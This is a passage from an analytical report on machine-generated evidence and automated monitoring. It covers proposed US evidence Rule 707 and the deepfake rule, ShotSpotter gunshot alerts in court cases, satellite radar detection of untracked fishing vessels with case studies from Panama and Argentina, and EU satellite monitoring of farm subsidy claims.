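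Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market group, pointed out that the term literally covers a computer printout. The law firm Proskauer notes in its summary of the debate that trial lawyers worried about location data and surveillance footage, which courts admit every day. Others found the rule too narrow because it would apply only when a party admits that a machine produced the evidence.

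The Justice Department thought existing rules were sufficient. In a letter that Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* describes, it predicted that the proposed rule would "create problems where few problems currently exist". The American Bar Association also called the proposal redundant, according to Lexvisio (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties are already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. Their claim is hard to check because judges have no reason to write an opinion about a printout they admit without objection. But it fits the gap that Furman describes, and the department and the American Bar Association cannot close that gap by pointing to Rule 702 if judges are unsure whether it applies.

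The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) that the rule would let in more unreliable testimony. At present, a cautious judge can insist on an expert. The rule would give parties an approved way to present machine output without paying for one, and the jury would get a conclusion that no witness could be questioned about.

The committee answered that it wanted to protect people from parties who already leave the expert out. It also rewrote the draft so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced its output. Other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate, could suffice only in exceptional circumstances.

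This answers only part of the objection. The expert has to convince the judge, usually before the trial, and the party may then present the output to the jury without calling her to testify. The draft's explanatory note acknowledges this and suggests that the judge warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable because a machine produced it. That warning would be the same for a good system and a bad one, so jurors would learn more from the system's error rate, if a suitable test existed.

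One submission in a hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) also disputed the vocabulary, arguing that the committee should write standards for machines instead of making judges translate language written for human experts. But the same program would then be subject to different rules depending on whether an expert presented its output.

### The redraft and the October meeting

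On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance Rule 707. It had a new draft, but the changes were large enough to require a second round of public comment, and the committee chose to consult technical experts first. In June it sent its parent body, the Standing Committee, a report that asked for votes on changes to other rules but covered AI for information only.

The redraft replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence", which it defines as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people set. It requires notice to the other side, and it replaces the exemption for simple instruments with one for facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof.

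The explanatory note lists what a judge should examine:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records it keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce the output
- whether independent evaluators and the other side can get access to it, for example through research licences
- whether the other side has received enough information about how it works

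If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. A party could still get it admitted by having an expert describe the system's training and show through validation studies that errors are rare. This exception seems right for systems such as VFRAME's bomb detector. Even its makers can't fully describe its inner workings, but anyone with suitable images could test it.

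The committee met experts in Boston on 15 October 2026 but did not settle the matter. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as moving towards shelving the AI project. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) had estimated in May that any version of the rule was more than three years from taking effect. Until a rule takes effect, judges will continue to use Rules 702 and 901.

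### Deepfakes before the same committee

Rule 707 concerns output that a party admits came from a machine. The committee has a separate draft, Rule 901(c), for recordings that one side says are AI fabrications. The challenger would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the recording is fake. The side offering it would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely genuine than not, a higher standard than the usual one for authentication. Testimony from a witness who was there would ordinarily no longer be enough, because a good fake can fool the witness too.

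The case for waiting is that courts have seen few such disputes. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that 15 of the 931 federal judges who replied to a January 2026 survey said a litigant had challenged a recording or photograph as a deepfake. At the May meeting, one committee member added that anyone who offers a fake commits a crime, which should deter most people.

A count of challenges leaves out the fakes that nobody questioned. One judge told the surveyors about a federal case in Texas in which a person was indicted based on fabricated audiovisual material that an informant had given the government. The government later dropped the case without explanation, and the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. There is no public indication that forensic examination exposed the fabrication, and nobody has established that AI was involved.

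At the Boston meeting, Shira Anderson, a policy lawyer at OpenAI, doubted that there would ever be a scientific method for detecting AI images. If she is right, disputes will depend mostly on a file's history. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, has suggested facts that could support a challenge, such as missing metadata, gaps in the chain of custody and a missing original file. Much genuine war footage from social media has all three problems. A judge who treated Capra's list as a checklist would put the burden of proof on the people least able to meet it.

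### A gunshot alert in court

Acoustic gunshot detection, which American police use routinely, shows how these rules apply to a machine witness. The best-known system is ShotSpotter, made by a company now called SoundThinking. It uses microphones on rooftops and lamp posts, typically about 20 per square mile.

Locating a bang is a matter of geometry. Sound travels about 343 metres a second, so if it reaches microphone A half a second before microphone B, the source is about 170 metres nearer to A. In general, if *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub> are the distances from the source to the microphones, *t*<sub>A</sub> and *t*<sub>B</sub> the arrival times and *c* the speed of sound, then

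*d*<sub>B</sub> − *d*<sub>A</sub> = *c*(*t*<sub>B</sub> − *t*<sub>A</sub>).

The points that satisfy this equation form a curve on the map. A third microphone gives a second curve, and the source lies where the two cross. More microphones help expose mistakes. Echoes are the main problem. If a microphone hears only a reflection that has travelled 34 metres farther than the direct sound would have, its arrival time is a tenth of a second late and its curve is in the wrong place.

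Deciding what made the bang is harder. A classifier trained on earlier recordings sorts probable gunfire from fireworks, helicopters and other noises. An employee then listens to the clip, looks at the shape of the sound wave and decides, usually within a minute, whether to alert the police. She can overrule the software. If the case goes to court, an analyst may review the recordings and write a detailed report on the number, timing and position of the shots.

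The company has claimed 97% accuracy for the years 2019 to 2021, with a false alarm rate below 0.5%. It based these figures largely on errors that its police customers reported, so an alert counts as correct if officers find nothing and nobody reports an error.

An August 2021 report by Chicago's Office of Inspector General covered 50,176 alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1%. The other alerts were not necessarily false, because people pick up cartridge cases, revolvers don't eject them, and officers search in the dark. But if 97% of the alerts were right, police found no evidence of a gun crime after roughly 44,000 real incidents of gunfire. The proportion of correct alerts probably lies somewhere in the wide range between 9.1% and 97%.

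Later findings are closer to Chicago's. New York City's comptroller reported in 2024 that of 940 alerts in June 2023, police confirmed 13% as shootings, classified 5% as unfounded and could not confirm the other 82%. Chicago switched its system off in September 2024.

Firing real guns at known locations can measure how many shots a gunshot detection system misses. In a 2006 test funded by the US Justice Department, ShotSpotter detected 99.6% of 234 shots. But such a test can't show what share of alerts are true, because that also depends on how many fireworks and backfiring cars there are near the microphones.

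Courts have divided on whether to admit evidence from ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones to detect and locate gunfire. Nebraska's Supreme Court upheld its use in *State v. Hill* (2014). In *People v. Hardy* (2021), a California appeals court held that a trial judge should not have admitted it without first holding a hearing on whether scientists accepted the method. Courts are more willing to accept an alert when police use it only as a reason to stop someone. In *United States v. Rickmon* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld a stop based on an alert, emergency calls and other circumstances, but did not decide whether an alert alone would be enough.

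The case of Silvon Simmons shows why the human steps matter. A police officer shot Simmons in Rochester, New York, in 2016 and said Simmons had fired first. ShotSpotter's software had classified the noise as a helicopter, but an employee changed this to gunfire. The company later raised its count of the shots to four, and then to five after the police asked it to look again. The officer had fired four, so a fifth shot could incriminate Simmons. A jury acquitted him of attempted murder but convicted him of possessing a gun. The judge later threw out that conviction, finding the ShotSpotter evidence unreliable.

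The safeguards depend on how the prosecution presents such evidence.

| Form of the evidence | What the judge checks | Whom the defence can question at trial |
|---|---|---|
| Printed alert with a written certificate | Authenticity; reliability only if the judge extends Rule 702 | Possibly nobody |
| Alert read out by a police officer | The same | An officer who may not know how the system works |
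| Report explained by a company analyst | Rule 702's four requirements | The analyst |
| AI output under the redrafted Rule 707 | The same four, ordinarily with an expert's help | Possibly nobody |

The employee who listens to the clip complicates the first two rows and the last. If the alert is her opinion, it is a human statement, and the defence can object that it is hearsay. If it is the software's output, the redrafted Rule 707 would apply. A prosecutor might choose whichever description helped the case. The right to confront the employee is also uncertain, because the Supreme Court treats statements made to deal with an emergency differently from those made for use at trial. The analyst's later report is much more clearly a statement made for use at trial.

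Defence lawyers can usually obtain the audio clip, the alert and any report for trial. They should also ask for the log of changes, since the changes were the most revealing part of the record in the Simmons case. The company treats its software as a trade secret and doesn't tell even the police exactly where its microphones are, so an outside expert can't recalculate where a sound came from or test whether the classifier mistakes fireworks for gunfire. The full audio is the most urgent request because the microphones keep it for only about 30 hours. By the time the accused has a lawyer, often only what the company chose to save remains.

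## Fishing vessels tracked by satellite

Some fishing operators try to mislead the systems that monitor them, and the main way of tracking their vessels depends on a transmitter that the crew controls. Governments and charities therefore compare the positions that ships report with satellite detections of ships.

### Signals the crew controls

Engineers designed the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to stop ships colliding. Every few seconds, a transmitter on the ship broadcasts the ship's identity number, position, speed and course to anyone nearby with a receiver. Satellites also pick up the messages, so much of the world's shipping can be mapped. Many countries also require fishing boats to carry a separate vessel monitoring system (VMS), which reports to the regulator at regular intervals. The public usually can't see VMS data.

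The simplest deception is to switch AIS off. CNN's *Why Argentina's military is deploying to surveil hundreds of Chinese fishing boats* reports that fishing vessels near Argentina's waters did this about 500 times in one year. AIS messages also carry no cryptographic signature, so a crew can enter another ship's identity number or connect the transmitter to a device that supplies false positions.

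Outsiders can also falsify a ship's position. A ship's navigation receiver works out its location from the travel times of faint radio signals from at least four satellites. A jammer drowns those signals in noise, while a spoofer transmits imitations with slightly different timing, so that the receiver calculates a false position without warning. A shift of one microsecond changes the apparent distance to a satellite by about 300 metres. In June 2017, receivers on more than 20 ships in the Black Sea showed them at an airport. Those crews were victims, so a false position does not prove that a ship's own crew falsified it.

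Some false tracks are easy to spot because they cross a mountain range or jump 500 kilometres in a minute. A satellite receives AIS only from the region below it, so any message it receives that gives a position on the other side of the world must also be false. A plausible false track in the right region passes both checks, and to detect it the verifier needs a measurement that does not come from the ship.

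### Finding a ship by radar

A radar satellite sends microwave pulses towards the sea and records the echoes. Flat water reflects most of each pulse away from the satellite, while a steel hull reflects much of it back and appears as a bright dot. The method works at night, through cloud and without the crew's cooperation.

The best-known study of this kind is *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (2024), by Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues. Several of them work for Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit that publishes maps of fishing activity. The team used images from Sentinel-1, a pair of European satellites that covered the world's coastal waters about every six days. The images have a resolution of about 20 metres, so a typical trawler is only a pixel or two long.

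Their software first looks for pixels much brighter than the sea around them. If *μ* is the average brightness of the surrounding water and *σ* its standard deviation (how much the brightness varies), the software flags a pixel of brightness *x* when

*x* > *μ* + *nσ*.

Rough water is brighter than calm water, so a fixed brightness limit would flag storm waves as ships. The researchers set *n* between 14 and 24, depending on the satellite and the period, so that the method found about 60% of ships between 15 and 20 metres long.

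A neural network then processes a small tile of the image around each flagged spot to determine whether a real object is there and estimate its length. The researchers trained and tested it on about 12,000 labelled examples, and it was right on 97.5% of the examples held back for testing. Its length estimates were typically off by 22 metres. The researchers used separate filters for some false detections. For example, a car driving fast along a coastal road can appear in a radar image more than a kilometre from the road, sometimes in the sea. Excluding the places where this could happen removed about 1% of detections.

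Another network separates fishing vessels from other ships, with 90.5% accuracy. Each ship appears as a dot with hardly any shape, so the network instead uses the ship's estimated length and 11 maps of the surrounding 100 kilometres, showing such things as depth, distance from port and water temperature. Because it infers a ship's type from its size and surroundings, it can work well for global statistics but would be weak evidence against a particular ship.

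### Matching dots to signals

The last step is to match each dot to an AIS signal. The image and the messages rarely have the same timestamp, and a ship travelling at 10 knots covers about 3 kilometres in ten minutes. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, developed a way to allow for this, which the 2024 study improved. From a year of AIS data, about 10 billion positions, the researchers worked out where a ship of a given type and speed is likely to be a given number of minutes before or after a message. They then scored every possible pairing of a ship and a dot:

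score = *p* × *L*<sub>detect</sub> × *L*<sub>match</sub>

Here *p* measures how likely the ship was to be at the dot's location, *L*<sub>detect</sub> is the chance that radar would have detected it, and *L*<sub>match</sub> reflects how well its registered length agrees with the length estimated from the image. The software accepts the best pairs above a threshold and classes any unmatched dot as "not publicly tracked", more commonly called a dark vessel.

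If the threshold for matching satellite detections to AIS signals is too high, ships that were broadcasting are labelled dark, and if it is too low, dark ships are given the identities of other vessels. Paolo and colleagues estimated that 17 million ships with AIS should have been detected in their images, and chose the threshold that produced 17 million matches. This makes the total about right but does not show that any particular match is correct. A dark-vessel label is therefore of little use to a court without the matching rules behind it. *DarkVesselNet* (2026), which proposes a system for combining such data, advises against applying the label unless those rules are documented.

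### Three-quarters of the fleet

The 2024 study covered the years 2017 to 2021 and more than 15% of the ocean, mostly near coasts, where over 75% of industrial activity takes place. It used about 750,000 radar images and 53 billion AIS positions, and detected ships 23.1 million times. Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with between 21% and 30% of other ships.

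AIS data alone had suggested that Europe and Asia fish about equally. With radar included, Asia accounts for 70% of fishing vessel detections. A verifier who relied on AIS would therefore look hardest at the fleets that report their positions. From 2017 to 2019, the world's highest density of fishing vessels was off the Korean peninsula's west coast, in a fishery that earlier maps had missed. Activity there peaked each May, when China closes its own waters to fishing.

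A vessel can be untracked without breaking any law. Which vessels must carry AIS depends on their country, size and activity, satellite reception is poor along some busy coasts, and some governments restrict data from receivers on land. A vessel may also report to its own regulator through VMS. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) estimates each vessel's type and tonnage from the radar image to try to work out whether its transmitter should have been on.

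How many ships radar misses depends mainly on their size.

| Length of ship | Share detected by radar |
|---|---|
| Over 50 m | More than 95% |
| 25 to 50 m | About 80% |
| 15 to 20 m | About 60% |
| Under 15 m | Most missed |

The researchers measured these rates using ships that were broadcasting AIS, because they had to know that a ship was there. The rates could be lower for dark vessels if more of them have wooden or fibreglass hulls, which reflect radar poorly. False alarms are harder to measure because nobody has a list of places without ships. The researchers counted unexplained detections in remote waters where they expected hardly any vessels, and concluded that at most about 2% of all detections were false.

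Missed vessels matter most when someone uses the data to show that an area is free of illegal fishing. Scoop's *Satellite Imagery Detects Illegal Fishing Activity, Shows Strict Protections Work* (2025) reports a study in *Science* that combined satellite images with AI and found little or no industrial fishing in most strictly protected marine areas. This is encouraging evidence about large vessels, but Paolo and colleagues point out that many industrial fishing vessels are only 10 to 20 metres long, and the method misses many of those.

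### Newer satellites and AI agents

Global Fishing Watch has since added ordinary photographs from another pair of European satellites, Sentinel-2, which are sharper than the radar images but useless at night or through cloud. According to the organisation's report on 2025, *In landmark year for ocean transparency*, the photographs tripled its detection capacity, and its satellite data now contain 45 million vessel detections. The organisation says it helped bring about more than 400 actions against vessels that year. Skylight, a free monitoring platform run by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, detects more than 1.3 million vessels a month.

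The next step is to track small boats. Global Fishing Watch's *A Research Roadmap* (2026) describes using commercial satellites to photograph coastal waters around the world every one to three weeks. The team is also training models to recognise individual ships by their appearance, much as facial recognition identifies people. If this proves reliable, ships will no longer be able to hide their identity by switching off AIS.

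The same roadmap describes AI agents that watch vessels near marine reserves. The agents have flagged ships that switched off their transmitters nearby, and human analysts always review the results. Global Fishing Watch (2026) announced a partnership with Ai2 in September to develop such agents further. Ai2 has its own agent, which answers analysts' questions in plain language. GeekWire's *Ai2's Skylight project launches Shippy* reports that each answer links to the underlying records so analysts can check it.

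Outsiders can check much of this work. The Sentinel images are free to download, Global Fishing Watch publishes its data, and Ai2 has released Skylight's detection models. A shipowner's lawyer could get the same image and run the same software. Silvon Simmons's lawyers could not check ShotSpotter's evidence this way.

That may be harder with future satellites. allAfrica's *Illegal Fishing Is Thriving in African Waters* (2026) describes a design for 24 radar satellites that would pass over the seas off Somalia about once every 1.1 hours, at a cost of $347 million over five years. A single satellite would produce about 690 gigabytes of data a day, but ground stations in the region can receive only 120 to 360. Software on board would have to keep the images that might show a boat and discard the others. Nobody could later search the discarded images for boats that the software missed.

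### Twenty-one boats in a marine reserve

Even a perfect detection leaves out most of what a prosecutor needs. A radar image doesn't show a ship's name or flag, or whether its net is in the water. Whether the fishing was illegal depends on the ship's licence and gear, the date, and which side of a boundary the ship was on. A case from Panama shows how much this missing information matters.

The Cordillera de Coiba reserve covers about 67,900 square kilometres of the Pacific, dozens of miles offshore. Panama bans longlining there, a method that uses a line with hundreds or thousands of baited hooks. On 10 January 2025 the authorities noticed apparent fishing inside the reserve, using a vessel monitoring system (VMS) and two satellite platforms, Themis and Skylight, according to Panamá América's *Capturan varias embarcaciones involucradas en actividades de pesca ilegal*. They warned the captains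 to leave, but some ignored the warning, and patrols seized seven boats on 20 January. Two days later the government announced the operation as the largest of its kind in the country's history.

Mongabay's *What happened to the vessels Panama busted in 2025 for fishing* (2026) uses government files to trace the outcome. The files list 21 boats, all Panamanian longliners 10.5 to 17.8 metres long. Radar misses many boats of that size, and the case against the 21 relied mainly on VMS tracks.

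The tracks showed that the boats had been in the reserve, at least six of them for more than five days. Proving that they had fished there was harder, because a slow-moving boat may be waiting or drifting instead. Global Fishing Watch's analysts examined whole voyages to compare each boat's movements inside the reserve with its normal sailing. Global Fishing Watch's *From Detection to Deterrence* explains that officials also checked the tracks against logbooks and landing records where these existed. Panamanian law also prohibits sailing through the reserve below six knots on an irregular course, and a track can prove that offence without evidence that the boat had hooks in the water.

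The fisheries regulator then dismissed its cases against all seven boats that patrols had seized. It told Mongabay that several had no VMS, so it lacked satellite data to show they had been fishing. It also said that none had gear in the water when the patrol arrived. A Panamanian environmental group, CIAM, replied that two of the seven had VMS and that the law required the others to carry it, though the regulator cited a different law.

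The other 14 boats, which had not been seized, all received fines. Their owners appealed, disputing the regulator's reading of the tracks and citing the lack of direct evidence of fishing. The regulator reduced eight of the fines, one of them to zero. It had based some of the fines on the value of the tuna each boat landed, but could not show how much of the catch came from the reserve. The largest remaining fine was $12,000. The environment ministry separately sanctioned 13 of the 21 boats, and those cases were still under appeal in mid-2026.

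The regulator punished boats that it knew about only from their trackers and let off boats that patrols had caught inside the reserve. A skipper could reasonably conclude that it is safer not to carry a tracker. Panama is now extending compulsory VMS to 119 more vessels, which should weaken that incentive. Photographs of lines in the water, or records of where each boat hauled in its catch, would have helped more in these cases.

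The owners never accepted the findings. Fishers protested in the port of Pedregal and told reporters that they had only been passing through. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the tracks of the boats that stayed more than five days, but it is more plausible for some of the others.

A boarding at sea can supply the evidence that Panama lacked. In July 2026 Gabonese officers on a ship belonging to the conservation group Sea Shepherd stopped three trawlers in a marine reserve. None had a valid licence. One crew cut its net loose, and the patrol recovered it as evidence. FiskerForum's *Satellite intelligence leads to illegal trawler arrests* (2026) says the patrol knew where to look from Global Fishing Watch's analysis, and that the owner later settled with the authorities. Sea Shepherd's *Three Industrial Trawlers Arrested Fishing in Marine Protected Area in Gabon* (2026) says the ship's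 own radar found the fleet. Both may be true, since the analysis could have led the ship to the area before its radar picked up the trawlers. Still, the difference is a reason to be cautious about counts of actions that satellite data "supported".

### Fines without a patrol

Some governments have changed what they need to prove in illegal fishing cases. According to Noticias Ambientales' *Argentina strengthens zero-tolerance policy*, Argentina introduced a rule in 2026 under which any foreign vessel is presumed to be in violation if it makes fishing manoeuvres at less than six knots in the country's exclusive economic zone. A country controls fishing in this zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. Captains can respond with weather reports or records of a breakdown (MercoPress, 2026).

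FiskerForum (2026) reported in April that Argentina had fined the Bao Feng, a fishing vessel registered in Vanuatu, $900,000 without intercepting it. The coast guard had recorded the ship moving at under four knots inside the zone for more than an hour. Agenda Malvinas, an Argentine news site, says the government collected the fine, and it calls the evidence a "double validation" because the coast guard's own system and Skylight agreed. But if both took the ship's position from its own AIS signal, the second system added no evidence. A crew has little reason, though, to fake a signal that incriminates it.

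Mongabay's *Spain sanctions fishing vessels for illegally going dark near Argentine waters* (2024) reports that in December 2023 Spain sanctioned 25 of its own vessels for repeatedly switching off their trackers near Argentine waters between 2018 and 2021, with fines of up to €60,000. This offence is easier to prove because the government did not have to show what the crews did while the trackers were off. It still had to rule out innocent causes of a gap, such as a broken transmitter or poor reception.

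### What it takes to fool both sensors

If a crew falsifies its ship's AIS position, radar should detect a ship at the real position with no matching AIS signal, and no ship at the reported position. Switching AIS off leaves only the first discrepancy.

| | Radar detects a ship | Radar detects nothing |
|---|---|---|
| AIS reports a ship there | The two agree | False position, or radar missed the ship |
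| AIS reports nothing there | Dark vessel, poor reception or a radar error | Empty sea, or a dark vessel that radar missed |

To avoid leaving both traces, the crew would have to tamper with its own transmitter and also hide the vessel from a satellite hundreds of kilometres overhead. Powerful radars on the ground can disrupt satellite images, but they leave visible streaks, and trawlers do not normally carry them. Investigators also check suspect war footage against satellite images because the images are hard to tamper with.

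The bottom right corner of the table covers boats that both sensors miss. A satellite passed every six days in the study, so a boat that enters a reserve at a random time and stays for five days has a five in six chance of being there during a pass. Radar detects a boat between 15 and 20 metres long about 60% of the time, which makes its overall chance of detection about 50%. If the same boat stays for only 12 hours, the chance falls to 5%. The satellites' orbits are public, so a crew could lower it further by timing its visits to avoid the passes.

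A decoy could fool both AIS and radar. Suppose the crew of a 45-metre trawler puts its AIS transmitter on a 30-metre boat, then sails the trawler into a reserve. The signal and the radar would both show a vessel where the decoy is, and the software could easily miss the 15-metre difference in length because its estimates are typically off by 22 metres. If a satellite passed at the right time, the trawler would still appear as a dot with no matching AIS signal, but nothing would connect that dot to the trawler's name.

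The two sources are also less independent than they look, because researchers use AIS to train the software that reads the radar images. *Enhancing Maritime Domain Awareness using Latent Space Representations* (2026), for example, uses AIS to label whether patches of sea contain a vessel, and acknowledges that this labels some dark ships as empty water. If dark ships look like other ships on radar, the mislabelling only adds some noise. If they tend to be smaller or have wooden hulls, the model may learn to miss them.

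Aircraft provide a third kind of evidence. *'Dark vessels' spotted during patrol of Fiji Waters* (Nasokia, 2026) describes a New Zealand patrol plane that photographed fishing vessels in the Pacific with their transmitters off, including one in Tonga's waters with a discrepancy in its licence. A camera on a low-flying plane can record the name on a hull and the gear in the water. But flights are too expensive to cover an ocean, so patrols still need satellite data to decide where to send the plane.

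## Farm subsidy checks by satellite in the European Union

The European Union pays farmers for the land they farm. To claim the money, a farmer marks her parcels on an online map and states what she uses each one for, and a national paying agency decides whether she qualifies. Since January 2023, Regulation (EU) 2021/2116 has required each member state to check these claims with an Area Monitoring System, which uses satellite images to follow the land in every claim through the year.

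Inspectors used to check only a sample of applicants. In Ireland they visited at least 5%, according to Irish Farmers Journal's *Every farmer to be monitored for BISS and ANC in 2023*. *Discussion document on the introduction of monitoring to substitute OTSC* (Devos, 2017) set out how agencies could replace these on-the-spot checks with monitoring of all claims, and from 2018 the EU allowed them to do so. An early review by the European Court of Auditors found obstacles to wider use, and slower progress in monitoring environmental and climate rules than in checking basic area payments.

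### From reflected light to a coloured flag

According to the Department of Agriculture, Food and the Marine's *Area Monitoring System (AMS)* (2021), the Irish system uses two types of European satellite. Sentinel-1 carries the radar also used to detect ships, and Sentinel-2 records visible and infrared light. New images arrive every three to five days.

Living leaves absorb red light and reflect near-infrared light, while bare soil reflects similar amounts of both. Analysts combine the two in a vegetation index,

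(*N* − *R*) / (*N* + *R*),

where *N* is the share of near-infrared light that the ground reflects and *R* the share of red light. A dense crop that reflects 45% and 5% scores 0.8. Bare soil that reflects 30% and 20% scores 0.2.

Software averages the index over each parcel and plots it through the season. Spring barley starts near the value for soil, climbs until June and falls in July as the grain ripens. Field beans usually stay green some weeks longer. Grass keeps a high value except after mowing, when the index drops suddenly and then recovers. Ireland has a lot of cloud, and if it covers a meadow until the grass has regrown, these images don't show the mowing.

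Radar works through cloud, and its echo changes abruptly when a farmer ploughs because the soil becomes rougher. Radar is less useful for detecting mowing, since some vegetation always remains. Grazing is also difficult to detect. *Grazing Detection using Deep Learning and Sentinel-2 Time Series Data* (2025), a study done with Sweden's agriculture board, reports what its researchers believed was the first attempt to recognise grazing with machine learning from free satellite images.

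A classifier trained on the curves of other parcels estimates which crop or activity best explains each new parcel's curve, and the system compares that estimate with the farmer's claim. A green flag means that the evidence supports the claim, yellow that it is inconclusive, and red that it contradicts the claim. Agriland's *Nearly 1,500 AMS notifications issued to farmers* (2026) reports that the department can pay for both green and yellow parcels. The software therefore comes close to deciding compliance, but only when the result favors the farmer. A red flag selects the parcel for follow-up and starts an exchange with the farmer.

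### One field of beans

Suppose an Irish farmer declares three hectares of field beans and claims protein aid, an extra payment for such crops. In early July the vegetation index falls, as it would for barley, and the parcel gets a red flag.

The department posts a warning to her online account in mid-July. Under the 2026 timetable she has until 1 September to answer. If she did sow barley, she accepts the warning, drops the claim for protein aid and pays no penalty. If she did sow beans but they died back early in a dry summer, she rejects the warning and sends a photograph through AgriSnap, the department's app, which records where she took it. If the photograph doesn't settle the question, an inspector visits the field.

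The photograph is a useful second check because someone who can see bean pods in it can identify the crop despite the early ripening that caused the classifier's error.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1173* (2022) requires agencies throughout the EU to tell farmers what the system has found and let them correct their claims. Each country sets a deadline for corrections, which must fall at least 15 days before the first payment. This right does not cover breaches that satellites can't detect and an inspector has found.

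Agriland's *Over 5,500 AMS notifications sent to farmers this year* (2025) quotes a department spokesperson as saying that farmers are not penalized for failing to respond to a warning, but that they could receive lower payments and face penalties if the system finds that a parcel does not qualify. A farmer who disagrees with the final decision can go to the Agriculture Appeals Office. Its cases may not show much about the software's mistakes, though. Irish Farmers Journal's *Impossible to identify farmer who failed to tick ANC box* reports that, before the present system began, the office's records did not show why farmers had appealed under one of the main schemes.

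### How often the warnings are wrong

Agriland's *How many AMS notifications were sent for incorrect crops?* (2024) reports the unusually detailed figures for summer 2024 that Ireland's agriculture minister gave parliament. The rounded numbers in this table are calculated from the minister's percentages.

| Wrong-crop warnings, July to September 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Warnings sent | 3,341 |
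| Answers received (92%) | about 3,070 |
| Farmer accepted the warning (43% of answers) | about 1,320 |
| Farmer rejected it (53% of answers) | about 1,630 |
| Photographs supporting a rejection | 1,416 |
| Photographs the department accepted (76%) | about 1,080 |
| Photographs it found inconclusive | about 340 |

Inspectors had to visit the fields in the last row, and by the time of the minister's answer they had found that 29% of them had a different crop from the one claimed. If that share holds for all 340 fields, and each photograph belongs to one warning, about 1,420 warnings were right and 1,320, or roughly half, were false alarms.

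The classifier could still be very accurate, since 1,320 false alarms amount to about one in 800 of Ireland's roughly 1.1 million parcels. A large share of its warnings were false because real errors of the kind it flagged were almost as rare as false alarms.

Buildings and farm roads seem easier to identify than crops. In June 2025 the department sent 1,538 warnings about possible artificial surfaces, and farmers rejected 258, about a fifth of those they answered. However, farmers needed a photograph to reject a warning but not to accept one, so some may have accepted wrong warnings to avoid the effort.

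None of these figures shows how many false claims got a green or yellow flag. The paying agency in Cyprus estimates that more than 10% of farmers' declarations are wrong, according to *Space2Ground 2.0* (2026), a paper on combining satellite images with street-level photographs. In Ireland, wrong-crop warnings covered only 0.3% of parcels. Irish farmers may make fewer mistakes, the two countries may count mistakes differently, or the Irish system may miss many mistakes.

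The Cypriot figure also matters for training. *Space2Ground 2.0* uses farmers' own declarations as labels because nobody has visited all 325,673 parcels in the country. If many farmers declare abandoned land as cereals, a classifier may learn to approve such claims, much as a radar model trained on mislabelled dark ships may learn to miss them.

Errors are more likely on small parcels, and the Cypriot ones average about 0.4 hectares. A Sentinel-2 pixel is 10 metres wide, so a square parcel of that size covers about 40 pixels, but those along the edge also include part of the neighbouring field. Excluding a 10-metre border leaves about 19 pixels, or none if the parcel is a strip 20 metres wide with the same area. EUSPA, the EU's space programme agency, lists parcels below 0.2 hectares as hard to detect.

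### The yearly quality assessment

The EU requires each country to test its own system every year. The agency draws a representative sample of parcels and checks the system's decisions using field visits or images clear enough to show whether the decisions were correct. Because the sample includes parcels that the system approved, the test can find those it approved wrongly.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/149* (2026) sets out the measures, including the area, in hectares, on which the system made incorrect decisions. The agency also counts the parcels that the system found non-compliant and those that still broke the conditions after the correction deadline. A total in hectares suits an auditor who wants to know how much money was wrongly paid, but it can hide poor performance on small farms. One error on a 50-hectare field counts as much as errors on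 125 average Cypriot parcels.

Countries must report the results to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and propose fixes for any deficiencies. If a serious deficiency recurs for a second year without improvement, the Commission must request an action plan. The rules do not require anyone to publish the results, so a farmer who receives a warning cannot look up how often her country's system is wrong. The Irish minister's answer is only a partial substitute because it covers one kind of warning in one summer and no approvals.

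From 2026, the Commission limited the test to conditions that agencies can monitor with satellites or equivalent data. Ordinary national controls cover the other conditions. According to the European Commission's explanatory memorandum (2026), the main practical effect is fewer farm visits. The narrower test is a fairer measure of the software but a weaker check on the subsidies as a whole.

What satellites can detect may also start to influence the conditions for subsidies. The European Commission's *On the operation of the new delivery model by the Member States* (2026) urges governments to make more of their conditions monitorable. An agency can do that by finding better data, or by replacing a condition that matters for wildlife with one that is easier to check by satellite.

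### Checking everyone without punishing them

According to the same Commission report, farmers corrected claims covering 3.3 million hectares, about 2% of the EU's farmland, without penalty in claim year 2023. Many would otherwise have risked a fine for an honest mistake.

The 2022 regulation justifies this leniency by arguing that sanctions need not deter anyone if the agency checks every claim. Suppose a farmer makes a false claim worth *g*, the agency detects it with probability *d*, and detection costs her a penalty *k* as well as the claim. On average she gains

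(1 − *d*)*g* − *dk*.

When inspectors visited 5% of farms, *k* had to be more than 19 times *g* to make cheating unprofitable, even if they found every false claim on the farms they visited. If satellites detect 95% of false claims and the farmer can withdraw after a warning without penalty, *k* is zero. Her average gain is only 5% of *g*, but she risks nothing by trying, and each warning teaches her which false claims the system detects. The argument for leniency therefore depends on the detection rate, which the Irish figures do not measure.

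### What farmers gained and what they disliked

Farmers faced fewer inspections and learned of mistakes earlier, and the agencies could cover every farmer cheaply. The Irish service costs €1.13 million a year, or about €1 per parcel.

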